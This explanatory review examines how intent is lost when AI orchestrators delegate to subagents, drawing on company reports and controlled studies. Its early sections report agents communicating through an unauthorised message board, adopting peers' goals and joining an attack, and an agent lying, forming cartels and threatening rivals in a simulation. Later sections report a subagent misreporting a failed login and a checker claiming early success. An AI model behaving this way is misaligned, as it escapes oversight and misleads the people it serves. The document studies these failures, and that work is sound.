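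OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the official tool, where working with other agents improves results, and that further training then reinforced it. The claim about reinforcement is fairly easy to accept, because if an agent gets an answer from another agent and scores well, training will strengthen whatever it did to get that answer. The claim about the origin is more speculative. Agents that had learned to look for unintended tools might have discovered shared services without any collaboration training, and OpenAI reports that this kind of probing also increased in a run that contributed to the same model. Comparing models trained with and without the collaboration tool would help settle this, but OpenAI doesn't cite such a comparison in either of its accounts.

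The July tests are even weaker evidence for generalisation from the tool, because by then the model had more direct experience. According to OpenAI's technical report, it had trained while agents were already using an improvised message board on an internal server. When its agents set up another board in July, they may have been repeating something that had worked before.

Anthropic has stronger evidence about the cause of a different behaviour. In a simulated vending business, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's explanation lacks such a comparison, although Anthropic's doesn't show which of the two kinds of training was responsible.

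### Did training teach agents to defer?

An agent can be eager to talk to other agents without obeying them. Anderson also writes that OpenAI believes *subagent training*, in which models practise working under an orchestrator, played an important role in causing agents to defer to other agents.

In its own accounts, published the same day, OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training. It lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as a separate problem and observes that agents did not consistently distrust goals that others passed to them, but it doesn't attribute this to their practice as subagents.

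The closest support comes from an investigation of the incident for the evaluator METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents on the message board received assignments from other agents and may have taken them as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this. The investigators did not test that explanation, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. It is therefore well supported that agents took on one another's goals, and plausible but untested that subagent training caused it.

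The agents' reasoning also suggests other motives. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack because they thought the group's research into cheating would be broadly useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Researchers could try to tell whether an agent accepts assignments because they look useful or because it has learned to defer by having a peer hand out pointless work. An agent that has learned to defer would accept the work, while one that was judging its usefulness should turn it down.

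Anderson considers the behaviour less worrying if it comes largely from subagent training than if models have learned it as a general strategy for getting reward. A developer can change how it trains subagents, but a strategy that earns reward across many kinds of task would be harder to remove. Making agents less deferential also has a drawback, since, as Anderson notes, pressure to resist exploitation by other agents may tie a model more tightly to its current goal and make it harder to correct.

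### Whose instructions count

OpenAI plans to train models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which requires a rule for deciding what counts as authorised. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Rewarding clarification could help with bad briefs, because a subagent that has learned to ask questions may query an unclear brief before acting on it.

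The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, says that an agent's authority depends on its role in the conversation, whether it is a human or an AI. A Claude orchestrator has roughly the authority over its subagents that a business or a user has over Claude. A subagent should therefore follow a reasonable brief even without stated reasons, but give the orchestrator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. It should treat instructions from an agent outside that relationship only as information. Under the constitution, if an orchestrator passes on an approval it lacks the authority to grant, the subagent should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and check it before doing anything consequential.

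OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions by where they come from, with OpenAI's own rules above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. Text that reaches a model through a tool, such as a note an agent finds on a shared server, has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. The authority of a brief therefore depends on whether the software delivers it to a subagent as an instruction or as a tool result.

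These rules give an agent grounds to ignore a stranger on a message board, but they offer the charity little protection. The venue subagent's brief comes from an orchestrator that is entitled to give it, and the task looks harmless, so even a subagent that followed the rules perfectly could send the enquiries.

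## What do production research systems report about lost or misread intent?

A subagent that respects every rule about authority can still do the wrong thing if its orchestrator writes a poor brief. Anthropic and Cognition, the company behind the AI software engineer Devin, have both written at length about how orchestrators write briefs in practice, and a few users of such systems have added reports. Most of these accounts are anecdotes, the writers chose which cases to include, and the two companies sell the products they describe.

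### How Anthropic's Research system works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's own documents. A lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan to external memory, because the system cuts off the agent's context at 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then starts three to five subagents at once and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent searches, judges what it found, decides what to search for next and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either starts another round or stops. At the end, a separate agent adds sources for the report's claims.

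In the version of its research system that Anthropic described, the lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish. It couldn't correct a subagent that had misunderstood its brief, and the subagents couldn't exchange information with each other. A mistake in a brief therefore lasted for the subagent's whole run.

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, so the gain could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. In Anthropic's example, the request was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found them by dividing up the job, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. This request is very easy to delegate, because a subagent can look up one company's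 board without knowing about the other companies or why anyone wants the names.

Some of the gain probably comes from using more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic sees this as an advantage of the design, because separate contexts let a system read more than one context can hold. But it also means that the 90.2% gain doesn't measure how well the lead agent conveys what the user wanted, since a system could lose quite a lot of that intent and still perform better by reading much more.

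Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, is more cautious. It reports that multi-agent systems cost three to ten times as much as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs before discovering that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. Anthropic now expects the drawbacks of coordination to outweigh the benefits unless a job needs separate contexts, parallel work or specialised agents. It also warns that a multi-agent system often takes longer overall. The 2025 post reported time savings of up to 90% on complex questions, but that comparison was with Anthropic's own early agents, which ran their searches in sequence.

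### Cognition's case for one agent

In June 2025, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan argues that a subagent needs the full record of what the orchestrator has done, because a short message leaves out decisions that affect what the task means.

Yan's example is a request to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first might produce scenery that looks like Super Mario and the second a bird from some other game, and the orchestrator then has to combine the two. Yan thinks copying the user's request into both briefs wouldn't be enough. By the time a real system delegates anything, it has usually had a long exchange with the user, read files and asked questions,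 all of which affects how a subagent should read the request.

Even when given the full history, subagents working in parallel can make conflicting decisions. In a talk recounted in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan points out that an agent's actions carry unstated decisions. Two subagents building parts of the same screen might choose different visual styles and code libraries, and the screen would be unusable even if each part were good on its own.

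Yan therefore recommended a single agent with one continuous history. Where that wasn't practical, subagents could work one after another, each with full knowledge of what the last one had done. Long jobs eventually outgrow the context, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out the details worth keeping. Its summaries can also leave out something important. They may well be better than a brief written by an orchestrator while doing other work, though Yan offered no measurements of either. The game and screen examples are illustrations, not failures from Cognition's records.

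The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic also considered most coding a poor fit for multiple agents, because fewer of the tasks are truly independent and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Claude Code's subagents at that time answered questions while the main agent wrote the code. The main difference between research and coding is that a research subagent only reads, so misunderstanding its brief mostly wastes searches or leaves a gap, whereas a subagent that builds something carries the misunderstanding into the product.

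### What Cognition changed in 2026

By April 2026, Yan had revised the advice. Cognition now said that a "narrower class" of multi-agent systems works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents can think about a piece of work but only one should change it.

The best-documented case is code review. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarises Cognition's account, one instance of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, writes the code, and a separate agent reviews it without seeing the user's instructions or the first agent's reasoning. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes), about 58% of them severe.

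This looks like the opposite of sharing everything. Cognition says the fresh context helps because the reviewer avoids the clutter of hours of work and the first agent's assumptions. The reviewer can, for example, question an insecure design that the user asked for by mistake. The first Devin, whose context includes what the user wanted, then decides which findings to act on. Cognition relies on this step to keep the two agents from looping, disobeying the user or doing work outside the request.

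Cognition doesn't compare this reviewer with one that had the full history, so its figures don't measure how much the fresh context contributes. The arrangement still makes sense as a way to protect intent, because the reviewer, which lacks the user's instructions, only advises the agent that has them, and that agent makes the changes.

Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinating Devin that splits up a large job, briefs a separate Devin on each piece and resolves conflicts between the results. The managed Devins write code in parallel, so the single-writer rule seems to apply within one piece of work, not across a whole project. The jobs Cognition suggests, such as testing each page of an application or auditing each software package, are easy to split up. Even so, ZenML lists several communication problems that Cognition considers unsolved, including how a managed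 agent should report a discovery that ought to change the others' work.

### Vague briefs

Anthropic at first let its lead agent write short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. All three had interpreted the instruction reasonably. The lead agent knew what the user had asked, but it didn't specify which shortage or years to research, or how to divide the work.

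The lead agent also has to write its first briefs early, when it may know very little about the subject it is dividing up. Its prompt, published by Anthropic and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), instructs it to do any quick initial planning itself and then run several subagents in parallel, typically three.

Anthropic's remedy was to teach the lead agent to put four things in every brief. For the charity's venue search, they might look like this:

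- **Objective:** find out which of these six venues are free on 14 May and what each charges for forty people.
- **Output format:** a table with one row for each venue.
- **Tools and sources:** web search, preferring each venue's own site.
- **Task boundaries:** leave catering and travel to the other subagents.

This would have prevented the confusion over semiconductors, but it would not necessarily stop the venue subagent from sending enquiry forms to the four venues that publish no calendar. Anthropic introduced task boundaries so that subagents wouldn't duplicate work or leave gaps. An orchestrator could use that heading to pass on the manager's instruction not to contact anyone, but the heading doesn't obviously call for it. None of the four headings covers why anyone wants the table.

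Anthropic says that agents duplicate work and miss information without detailed briefs, but it gives no figures comparing results before and after it made briefs more detailed. Its early tests used about twenty queries, which it considered enough because early changes had such large effects. An AI grader scored the answers for accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. Completeness is the closest of these to fidelity to intent, but it measures whether the answer covers everything the user asked for, so a system could score full marks while including something the user had ruled out. The advice to write detailed briefs has spread anyway, and slides from a UT Austin course teach the same four parts as a "contract".

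Coding tools had a simpler version of this problem in 2024. A large model would describe a change in words, and a small, fast model would rewrite the file. The small model often misread ambiguous descriptions. Yan told jxnl.co that when users of tools such as Cursor and Windsurf complained about botched edits, the cause was often a detail the large model had left out. The usual remedy was to stop delegating, and according to *Cognition / Devin*, one model now more often decides on an edit and makes it in the same step.

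### Missing purpose

People testing Anthropic's early research agents noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms, sites written to rank highly in search engines, over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs. A content farm can satisfy an instruction to find information on a topic, but the users wanted reliable information and presumably thought this too obvious to mention.

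Anthropic says that adding guidance on judging sources to its prompts helped resolve the issue. A developer can write a purpose into the prompts once if nearly every user shares it. The need for approval from the charity's trustees applies to only one request, so a developer can't include it in advance.

Willison (2026) quotes a more drastic example from a game developer who used GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The model secured the insecure features throughout the product by switching them off, and left a note to turn them on again after the fixes. The security work was meant to produce a game that people could play safely, and switching the features off defeated that purpose. The risk would be the same if an orchestrator had written the instruction.

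One remedy is to divide work so that agents have less intent to pass to each other. Anthropic recommends dividing it according to what an agent needs to know, so that the agent that writes a feature also tests it. It advises against the common practice of having separate agents write, test and review a feature, because the tester doesn't know why the writer made particular choices. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. A separate agent can still do checks that need no background, such as running an existing set of tests.

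Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found that a Claude Code subagent doesn't get the *skills* active in the main session unless the orchestrator passes them on. Skills are files of guidance for a particular kind of work. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg describes loading them at the start of a session and assuming the subagents would follow them too.

Garg first considered making the orchestrator list its planned subagents and wait for approval, but it seemed likely that a person would soon start approving those lists without thinking. Instead, Garg has the orchestrator name the skills relevant to each task and point the subagent to the files, so that the subagent reads the original wording rather than a paraphrase. An orchestrator could likewise attach the user's own message to the brief. Yan is right that this wouldn't convey everything from a long conversation, but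 the manager's message would have been enough to tell the venue subagent about the trustees.

### Overlapping briefs

Briefs that are reasonable individually can conflict when subagents carry them out at the same time. In Garg's session, four subagents were reorganising part of a large program. Two had different tasks and files in the same area, so each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before starting. One subagent also ran `git stash`, which temporarily sets aside uncommitted changes across a whole project, while others were still writing to it. Nothing broke, but the command could have removed the others' work. An agent working alone can use it safely, and only the orchestrator could tell from the briefs that other subagents were working in the same project.

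Garg responded with a few standing rules. The orchestrator should prefer two to four subagents at a time and consider merging tasks before starting five or more. It should also treat a need for the same files as a reason to combine two tasks. Briefs for subagents running at the same time must not allow commands that affect the whole project. Garg describes these rules as exploratory. They came from one incident and suit one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and Garg hasn't tested them on other models.

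Anthropic's early lead agents had a more extreme version of the problem, starting 50 subagents for simple queries. Anthropic then wrote rules for matching effort to the question. Finding a simple fact takes one agent making three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison might take two to four subagents making ten to fifteen calls each, and complex research might use more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities. Anthropic says the rules help the lead agent avoid putting too much effort into simple queries, but doesn't say how much duplication remained.

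Cognition gives each managed Devin its own virtual machine, so no agent's commands can touch another's files. This would have prevented the danger from `git stash`, but it doesn't stop two agents from making incompatible choices. The coordinator finds those when it combines the agents' work, and by then each agent may have built a good deal on its own choice.

### Reports that hide a problem

Intent can also get lost when a subagent reports back, since the orchestrator usually judges the subagent's work by its report. Anthropic describes an "early victory problem" in subagents that check other agents' work. The checker runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. Anthropic advises explicitly ordering the checker to run the complete set of tests before approving anything, and to try inputs that should fail. It calls the explicit order essential but offers no measurements. The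 remedy also depends on the orchestrator's ability to write a good brief, which was already in doubt.

Anthropic suggests that subagents save long results to files and return only a reference, so that the lead agent doesn't have to retell them. This protects code and data from a careless summary, though a subagent can still put invented prices in the file.

Cognition's coordinator can read the full history of each managed Devin, send it corrections during the work and stop it. A coordinator that read the venue subagent's history would see the enquiry forms even if the final table didn't mention them. But reading everything undoes much of the benefit of having subagents. Garg's orchestrator suggested checking on its subagents, and the tool it used returned one subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long. This happened twice, and the transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's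 context, where they took up some of its attention for the rest of the session.

When Garg asked, the orchestrator judged that these checks had used more tokens than all the duplicated work. Garg treats that as the orchestrator's opinion, since token use wasn't counted for each call. Still, it suggests that the checking should happen outside the orchestrator's context. Anthropic's engineers did this after users complained that Research was missing obvious information. They added tracing to the live system, which let them diagnose whether bad searches, poor sources or broken tools were to blame. To protect users' privacy, they monitored patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but not the contents of individual conversations. Such monitoring can reveal a broken tool, but probably not that a brief left out a limit one user had set.

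*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a field report by a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen specialised AI roles, describes a remedy with a clearer result. The firm's agents used a tool that fetched and summarised web pages. When the tool couldn't read a PDF, it made up the contents from the title, and the agents had no sign that anything was wrong. The firm added a warning to the agents' instructions, but the warning failed three times. The firm then blocked the tool from opening PDFs, and the problem ended.

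### How often do agents ignore what they have been told?

The calligraphy firm is also unusual because it counted its failures. It used AI workers to search about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026. They found roughly 1,900 failures that someone or something had caught. They first searched conversations that contained words typical of a correction, then the rest. For each failure, they judged whether the agent had the relevant rule or fact in its context.

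| What the agent had | Conversations with signs of a correction (795 failures) | All other conversations (1,118 failures) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No relevant rule or fact | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| The rule, without the background that shows when it applies | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| The rule and its background, but the agent didn't recognise that it applied | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| The rule and its background, which the agent recognised and overrode | 12.1% | 12.7% |

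The first row could be far larger in a hierarchy, so it doesn't establish that missing information is rare in delegation. Every role at the firm loads shared rules and reference documents when it starts, and a human directs the work, whereas an isolated subagent has only what its orchestrator and developer gave it. The second row is the nearest equivalent to a brief that gives an instruction without its purpose.

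The more useful finding for delegation is that agents often fail to apply a rule they have. The firm also replayed real failures 192 times, using three models of different ability, with the relevant rule either included or removed. The most capable model repeated the failure 9% of the time without the rule and 3% with it. These percentages are based on small counts, but they suggest that adding "don't contact any venues" to the brief would help considerably, though it wouldn't guarantee compliance.

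The firm reports that AI workers labelled its data, and that the evidence they quoted fully supported only 44% of their labels. A second, stricter search agreed moderately well, but only on the broad point that loading more knowledge wouldn't have prevented most of the failures. The split between failing to recognise a rule and overriding it is much less certain.

The firm also had to correct its account of what catches failures. In 19 cases, agents had redone work that the firm had already settled. The human caught 14 of these, automatic checks caught five, and the written rules caught none. After publication, the firm realised that its method couldn't have credited the written rules with anything, because a rule that works leaves no failure to find. An automatic check leaves a record each time it blocks something, although only about one in eight alarms from the firm's checks on writing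 was genuine.

All these accounts share a related bias, because builders can only report failures that somebody noticed. Duplicated searches are easy to spot in a log, but when a brief leaves out a limit, work that follows the brief looks fine. To estimate how often limits go missing, researchers have to write down the intent beforehand and check every run against it, including those that seemed to go well.

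## What have controlled experiments found about where intent is lost?

Researchers can give tasks with known answers to both a single agent and an orchestrator with subagents, then compare the results. They have found that intent can be lost when the orchestrator writes the brief, when the subagent reads it, when the subagent reports back, and when the orchestrator combines the reports. The experiments mostly measured whether the final answer was right, so they provide much more evidence about whether agents do what requesters ask for than about whether they avoid what requesters rule out.

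### Simple questions, with and without subagents

The most direct test is *Lost in Delegation*, a November 2026 study from Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers asked language models for facts that anyone could look up, and compared four set-ups:

- **No tools:** the model answers from memory.
- **Single agent:** the model searches the web itself.
- **Forced delegation:** an orchestrator that can't search must send each question to a subagent that can.
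- **Optional delegation:** the orchestrator may answer from memory or send the question to a subagent.

In each run, the orchestrator and its subagents used the same model but had separate contexts. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B.

Each request asked for one kind of fact, usually about several items: the release years of five books, the ages at which a year's Nobel laureates won, the GDP growth of four countries, or the launch years of four products. None of these facts depends on another, so the requests should be easy to divide. The researchers made two versions of each dataset, one with facts from before the models' *knowledge cutoff* (the date when a model's training text ends) and one with facts from 2025 or 2026.

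| Set-up | All questions, before cutoff | All questions, after cutoff | GPT-5 on GDP, before cutoff | GPT-5 on GDP, after cutoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.35 |

The figures are the average share of correct answers. Delegation made little difference on older facts. On newer facts, the single agent did almost as well as it had on older ones, but scores fell by about ten percentage points under both optional and forced delegation. Optional delegation did slightly worse than forced delegation, partly because orchestrators answered about a fifth of the items from memory and sometimes misremembered.

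The effect of delegation varied widely between models. GPT-5's sharp drop on the 2025 GDP questions accounts for more than a third of the average gap between forced delegation and a single agent. On the same questions, Claude did slightly better with subagents (0.73) than alone (0.68). Qwen, the weakest model, gained from forced delegation in six of its eight tests. Delegation doesn't always lose information, but it can fail badly even on a simple task that the model is good at.

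The limits on searches and page views may have put delegation at a disadvantage. Each subagent could run two searches and open three pages per brief. A single agent working on four countries had eight searches and twelve pages in total, so it could use fewer on an easy country and more on a harder one. However, the orchestrator could send out two briefs per country, which gave the delegated set-ups more searches overall.

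### Writing the brief

In one request, GPT-5 had to find the release years of a list of titles, including *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. The request apparently didn't say the titles were books, because the researchers counted "book" or "novel" as a detail the orchestrator had added. GPT-5's training text ended in September 2024, so it had no information about the novel, but it did include a song with the same name. GPT-5 told a subagent to find the release year of "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron". The subagent looked it up and answered 2015, the song's release year, instead of 2026.

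The subagent followed its brief exactly but missed the requester's intent entirely. In the charity example, the orchestrator left something out of the brief, but here it added something. The addition also hid the title's ambiguity. Given only the title, a subagent might have found and mentioned both the song and the novel. The subagent also didn't see the other titles on the list, which were the best clue to what the requester meant because they were also books.

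GPT-5 made this kind of mistake often. The researchers used another AI model to pick out details that briefs had added to the request. For older books under forced delegation, GPT-5 named the type of work in up to 98% of its briefs, and 93% of these additions were correct, compared with only 6% for 2026 books. The other three models' additions were also much less reliable for the 2026 books. Orchestrators seem to fill out briefs from memory, which helps when they recognise the subject but misleads the subagent when they don't.

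Single agents also add wrong details to their searches, though less often. They read the results with the whole request still in context, so they are more likely to notice the mistake.

The researchers doubt that telling orchestrators to avoid assumptions would solve this, because some assumptions help. In another brief, an orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which led the subagent to the right book. Some builders attach the original request to each brief, which would have shown the subagent the other titles, but the researchers didn't try this.

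Newer models have later training cutoffs, but people will always ask about things that happened after the cutoff. It is less clear whether newer models would still write a guess into a brief as if it were a fact, because the study includes no OpenAI or Anthropic models later than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both date from 2025.

### Reading the brief

A subagent may come across evidence that its brief is wrong and fail to use it. In one case, GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked a subagent for the release year of the most notable film or short film titled *The Calamity Club*, which is in fact a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel appeared in the subagent's search results three times, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 put that year in its final answer.

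The orchestrator made the first mistake, but the subagent could have corrected it by reporting that it had found a new novel and no such film. Instead, it treated "film" as settled and gave a year because its brief was to find one. The answer therefore met neither the brief nor the requester's need. The study has no count of how often subagents did this, so the case shows only that it can happen, even when the evidence is easy to find.

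### Reporting back

Websites often refuse requests from automated systems. Single agents were refused on 13% of their attempts to open a page, compared with 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. On the affected items, single agents still answered correctly about 73% of the time, while the rate was 54% with forced delegation and 52% with optional delegation.

A single agent sees the refusal and can try another site, whereas an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent mentions it. The difference in accuracy fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since refusals may have occurred on different questions in each set-up.

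The researchers also tested a remedy by telling subagents to report the address of any page they couldn't open, then rerunning the 2025 GDP questions. GPT-5 improved from 0.35 to 0.44 with forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 with optional delegation, still far below the 0.89 it scored alone. The other model they tried, gpt-oss-120b, got worse by about as much. Each result rests on 30 requests, and the margins of error in the main experiment were around ten points either way, so all these changes could be chance. Even if GPT-5's improvement is real, something else caused most of its loss, and the researchers didn't establish what.

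A second remedy, telling agents not to repeat a search in slightly different words, made almost no difference. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a fuller subagent report with three parts: the state of the work, a request for any change of direction, and the evidence behind the report. Removing any one part lowered the success rate on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, and removing the evidence lowered it most. Without evidence, an orchestrator can't easily judge whether a report is reliable or whether to change its own plan. Each result is an average of only two runs.

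A poor report can also spoil later briefs. Ding and colleagues describe a task about teaching assistants' workloads in which GPT-5.6-Sol sent a subagent to analyse course data. The subagent took only a few steps and returned a short, incomplete summary. Other subagents used the summary without checking it to prepare a spreadsheet, a Notion page and an email. The system failed the task after 41 steps, whereas the same model working alone had solved it in 21.

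### Combining the reports

In the earlier example, an orchestrator rejected a subagent's correct date for a novel because it remembered a different year. Such challenges were rare in *Lost in Delegation*, where orchestrators challenged no more than 0.3% of correct answers.

The orchestrators were much more likely to send the same question out again. They did this after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about newer ones. GPT-5 did it most, repeating up to 54% of its tasks on the 2019 GDP questions. Asking twice is a reasonable precaution for an orchestrator that receives an answer without the source pages. But it adds cost, and it won't catch a mistake in the brief if the second brief repeats it.

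*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored the stages of delegation separately. It tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading sets of files, finding the cause of a software failure and writing long surveys of research. The orchestrator could see only part of the task's context, couldn't use tools, and had to assign all the work to subagents running on six smaller models. An AI judge then gave three marks out of 100, for how well the orchestrator divided the task, created and briefed subagents, and combined their results.

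Combining results received the lowest marks overall. The marks dropped most on long surveys and on tables that subagents had to fill in from many web searches, where the orchestrator must merge many partial results. Weaker models had particular trouble. The judge's marks correlated fairly well with a human's (0.68 to 0.79).

The marks for briefing are a weaker measure of whether intent was passed on. The judge assessed whether subtasks were concrete, bounded and actionable, and whether the choice of model was suitable. The charity's venue brief would have scored well on all of these, even though it left out the instruction not to contact anyone.

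GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator in *SwarmBench*, with an average score of 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. The smaller models scored between 18 and 24 when they worked alone. Most of the orchestrators were stronger models, so this comparison doesn't show how much delegation contributed. Gao and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could spend as much money working alone as it had spent as an orchestrator. It still did better as an orchestrator on three of four tasks. On long surveys, for example, it scored 40.5 as an orchestrator and 31.3 alone. Unlike *Lost in Delegation*, this test let the orchestrator use several different models, which may explain part of the gain.

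Gao and colleagues then gave orchestrators written lessons from earlier runs. GPT-5.4's score on finding the causes of software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4. The most useful lessons described each subagent model's strengths and weaknesses, which suggests that orchestrators had been assigning work with too little information about the subagents' abilities.

### An older catalogue of failures

The best-known study of failures in multi-agent systems is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They collected more than 200 transcripts, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from seven open-source systems. Six experts started without fixed categories, described the failures they saw in over 150 transcripts, and grouped similar failures together.

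Three of the experts then labelled the same five transcripts separately to test whether the categories were clear. Their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They rewrote the definitions and tried again on new transcripts, reaching 0.92 and then 0.84. OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed with the experts at 0.77, labelled the remaining transcripts.

The result, known as MAST, has 14 types of failure. Six of them bear on lost intent, though the third column is only a rough match:

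| Type of failure | Share of all failures | Where the loss mainly occurs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 11.7% | Reading the brief |
| Not following the task's requirements | 11.0% | Reading the brief |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.2% | Reading the brief |
| Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 3.3% | Any stage |
| Withholding important information | 1.7% | Reporting back |
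| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | Combining reports |

MAST attributes 42% of failures to "specification issues", a figure people sometimes cite, but most of that category is not lost intent. Repeating steps and failing to notice that a task is finished account for 27 of the 42 percentage points, and an agent can do either even when it has understood its task perfectly.

In one transcript, an agent's report was truthful but left out the reason for a failure. A supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app and gave it an email address as the username. The second agent opened the app's instructions, which stated that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported that the details were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without mentioning that the app required a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask why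 the login had failed, and the two kept trying until the task failed.

The low figure for withheld information probably understates the problem, because a missing fact is harder to spot in a transcript than a repeated step. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) later found a similar pattern. It sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types, and poor information sharing was among the rarest.

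Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. Clarifying the role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Checking the program against the task's overall aims, in addition to the existing code checks, raised it by 15.6 points. The second change is a promising way to preserve intent because it compares the finished work with what the requester wanted rather than with an intermediate instruction.

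More explicit requests didn't always help. When the researchers asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily word, it wrote one with a short, fixed list of words. They then asked for a new random word each day and ruled out a fixed list, but the next version also used one.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) still calls MAST the reference catalogue for multi-agent failures. But MAST's percentages are a poor guide to how often current systems fail, or to which failures are now most common. The systems it studied ran on GPT-4o and models from the Claude 3 family, which date from 2024, and one of them, ChatDev, completed only a third of its test programs, which were simple projects such as tic-tac-toe and sudoku. The types of failure remain more relevant, since a subagent can still act on a wrong assumption or leave something out of a report.

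### Do stronger models lose less?

Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models alone would not prevent these failures, because many came from how the systems organised their agents. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports this prediction.

In *MS-Eval*, Ding and colleagues wrote an ideal delegation plan for each task. They counted how often a model delegated when it didn't need to and how often it failed to delegate when it should have. They also measured how well the jobs it gave to subagents matched those in the plan. The match, *F*, balances the share of the model's delegated jobs that were in the plan against the share of planned jobs that it delegated. The overall score multiplies this by the average benefit over a single agent:

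score = F × (U_success + U_speed + U_cost) / 3

Each U is 50% when delegation makes no difference and higher when it helps. The best model, GLM-5.3, had a match of 51% and an average benefit of 48%, for a score of about 25%.

GPT-5.6-Sol, released in July 2026 and one of the newest models in the test, used subagents in 93.5% of the tasks that didn't need them. With subagents available, it solved nine tasks it had failed alone but failed 45 it had solved alone, so its success rate fell by 21.7 percentage points. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of the 45 failures to errors or unchecked work passing from one agent to another. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 4.2 points, and they attribute 14 of its 22 new failures to the same cause. Kimi K3, which delegated far less often, gained 10.2 points.

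These results may partly reflect the software, because Ding and colleagues ran every model in Kimi Code, which, like Kimi K3, comes from Moonshot. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 might do better in their own companies' tools. The match also depends only on the kind of work a subagent received, so a brief that asked for the right spreadsheet but left out one of the user's limits would still count as a match.

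Better planning alone might not help much. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the ideal plan for each task, it followed the plan closely and took fewer steps than a single agent, but it cost more and was no more successful.

A formal chain of command made little difference in an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of up to 80 Claude agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In one version, Anthropic named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. In another, Anthropic specified which teams to form, and in the third, it told the agents only to form teams and work together. All three produced bad games, which ran too fast for people and had baffling interfaces.

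Because every version failed, the experiment can't show whether a chief executive would help on a task that agents can do well. Anthropic also doesn't describe the chief executive's assignments, so readers can't tell whether they reflected the original request.

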